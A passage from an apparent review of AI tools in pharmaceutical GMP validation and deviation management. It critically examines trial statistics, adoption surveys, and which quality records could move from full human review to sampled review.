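*Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026, *Journal on Artificial Intelligence*) reports one of the more detailed trials. Amin tested two tools on one commercial platform, in a sandbox separate from live records. One tool compared the meaning of sentences to match about 650 requirements for computer systems to the tests that would verify them. The other used decision trees to grade 120 old deviations as minor, major or critical. Neither tool generated text. Experts reviewed every suggestion and saw the reasons behind it.

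Amin compared 12 rounds of validation work without AI and 12 with it. The work took 32% less time with AI (95% interval 25% to 38%). The share of deviation grades that matched the quality department's consensus rose from 82% to 90%, and kappa rose from 0.71 to about 0.85.

The time saving is easier to believe than the gain in accuracy. On 120 deviations, a rise from 82% to 90% is about ten more correct grades. If the tool led reviewers to correct ten wrong grades and change no correct ones, the evidence would be strong. If they corrected 20 but made ten correct grades wrong, McNemar's test would give a z of only 1.8, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The tool's inputs also included the deviation's impact on the product, which somebody presumably had to assess first, so grading from the raw report would be harder.

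Amin also ran the tools without reviewers on 30 of the deviations. Kappa was 0.74, and Amin concludes that automation without oversight introduces avoidable inconsistency. But unaided people had scored 0.71, so the grading tool alone did about as well. With 30 records, the uncertainty is roughly 0.2 either way, which is too much to rank the two. People using the tool did seem to do better than either alone.

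In one set of 180 requirements, experts accepted the matching tool's top suggestion 63% of the time, edited it 28% of the time and rejected it 9% of the time. A set took them 6.0 hours with the tool instead of 10.1, so it saved time even though some suggestions were wrong. Under Amin's own rules, a tool would be withdrawn if reviewers overrode more than 20% of its outputs in two consecutive cycles. If edits count as overrides, the rate here was 37%, and the tool would be at risk of withdrawal despite the time it saves. It is a good drafting aid but far from ready for sampled review.

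O'Conner (2025), in *When "Imperfect" AI Models Still Add Value In Pharma Quality*, gives a more flattering example, without naming the company. A vendor's model categorised deviations correctly about 80% of the time, while people at different sites were consistent only about 65% of the time. The column later describes this as an improvement in accuracy from 65% to 80%, but consistency and accuracy are different measures. Suppose each site chose the right one of three categories 80% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to other sites' mistakes and split evenly between the two wrong categories. Any two sites would then agree on about 66% of deviations, so the figures are compatible with a model that is no better than the people. O'Conner's recommendation to compare people alone with people using the tool is sound, as long as the comparison uses the same measure for both.

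Accounts of drafting tools contain even fewer numbers. *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management*, by Arora, describes a method where an investigator answers a fixed set of questions, Microsoft Copilot turns the answers into a report, and people review and approve it. Arora claims faster investigations and more on-time closures at a contract testing laboratory, but gives no figures. In a related webinar, more than 60% of participants named root cause analysis as the hardest and most resource-intensive step, and faster writing helps with that step only by freeing up time.

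Merck & Co. has since built a RAG system that finds similar past deviations and summarises them. Salami and Vyas write in *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process* that the system mostly limits generated content to low-risk areas and keeps people in charge. They report aims rather than results.

### How many companies use these tools

*AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) reports a poll of a webinar audience. Sixteen percent said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review. Another 28% were piloting limited, low-risk uses, 28% were exploring the idea, and nearly a quarter were not considering it.

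Anderson doesn't give the number of respondents. If there were 100, the true figure could be from about 10% to 24% because of sampling error alone. The respondents had also chosen to attend a discussion of GMP documentation, so they may not be typical. "AI or automation" can include software without AI, and the 16% excludes companies whose staff use chatbots without formal governance.

Other surveys have very different results, largely because their questions differ. King and Gangadhara (2026), in *80% of Healthcare Firms Are Exploring AI for Quality Management*, report a June 2025 webinar poll that combines people who were implementing AI with people who were seriously considering it. ZenQMS's *Quality Management Industry Report*, from a software vendor, found that 60% of respondents used AI for quality management or were open to it. About half were open to it but not yet using it, so only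 around a tenth were users. World Pharma Today describes a survey by the research firm Axendia in which 77% saw promise in generative AI for quality systems and for monitoring products on the market, but 12% used it for that purpose.

These surveys suggest that about 10% to 16% of organisations use AI in quality work, though none of the samples is clearly representative. Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* gives a higher figure of 34%, from GlobalData's survey of 157 pharmaceutical professionals, but that figure covers all kinds of work, including drug discovery.

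### Which records could move to sampled review

Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, argue that language models can start to make some GMP decisions themselves, including in the review of batch records and certificates and in parts of deviation and complaint work. They propose several layers of control, including software that checks that a batch number is valid before the model sees it, a second model that checks the first one's citations, and people who judge a sample of the same cases so that the company can track agreement. They expect more consistent decisions across sites and fewer unnecessary investigations, and want the system to miss no more quality problems than the old process. They warn that two language models can share the same weaknesses. The article is a proposal and reports no trial.

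Drapeau argues that a qualified person must remain at the decision point. A language model can be wrong in fluent, confident prose, so a confidence threshold may not catch the error, and a supplier can change a hosted model without anyone at the plant noticing. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. But Drapeau concedes that reviewers must catch failures that may be invisible in the finished text, and that automation bias makes this harder. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process, so it is hard for either side to show that its arrangement is safer.

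How easily a person can check the output seems a better guide than whether a language model produced it.

| Task | Main difficulty | Highest stage that seems defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Copying values from certificates | Misread characters | Sampled review |
| Grouping deviations for trend analysis | Vague or shifting categories | Sampled review |
| Finding similar past deviations | Missed cases are hard to notice | Sampled review, if investigators also search |
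| Flagging gaps in batch records | A missed gap looks like a complete record | Full review before release |
| Grading deviations | Experts disagree; serious cases are rare | Full review |
| Stating a root cause or closing a deviation | The answer may not be in the records | Full review |

Certificates are the strongest candidate for sampled review because the correct value is on the page and ordinary software can compare the copied value with its limit. A plant would still need much better than the 79% field accuracy on the MasterControl record before it stopped checking every value. Trend analysis tolerates more error. *Advancing GMP Applying AIML to Deviation Trend Analysis*, a conference talk, describes software that groups similar deviations and has a language model name each group. A badly named group wastes some of an analyst's time but doesn't cause a batch to be released. In the United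 States, sampled review of any of these outputs would still carry the regulatory risk that the Purolea letter created.

Drapeau makes a similar distinction within deviation work. A model may be able to retrieve and summarise old investigations without being able to determine a root cause, so a plant needs separate evidence for each ability.

A language model can also be useful without making the decision. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, recommends using language models as devil's advocates to challenge an investigator's conclusion. For the eye drops, the model might produce the objection that the report blames the operator although nobody has examined the alarm. A pointless objection wastes only a few minutes, but investigators may start to treat a lack of objections as approval. To check how often the model misses problems, a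 plant can give it some reports with known flaws and count how many it challenges.
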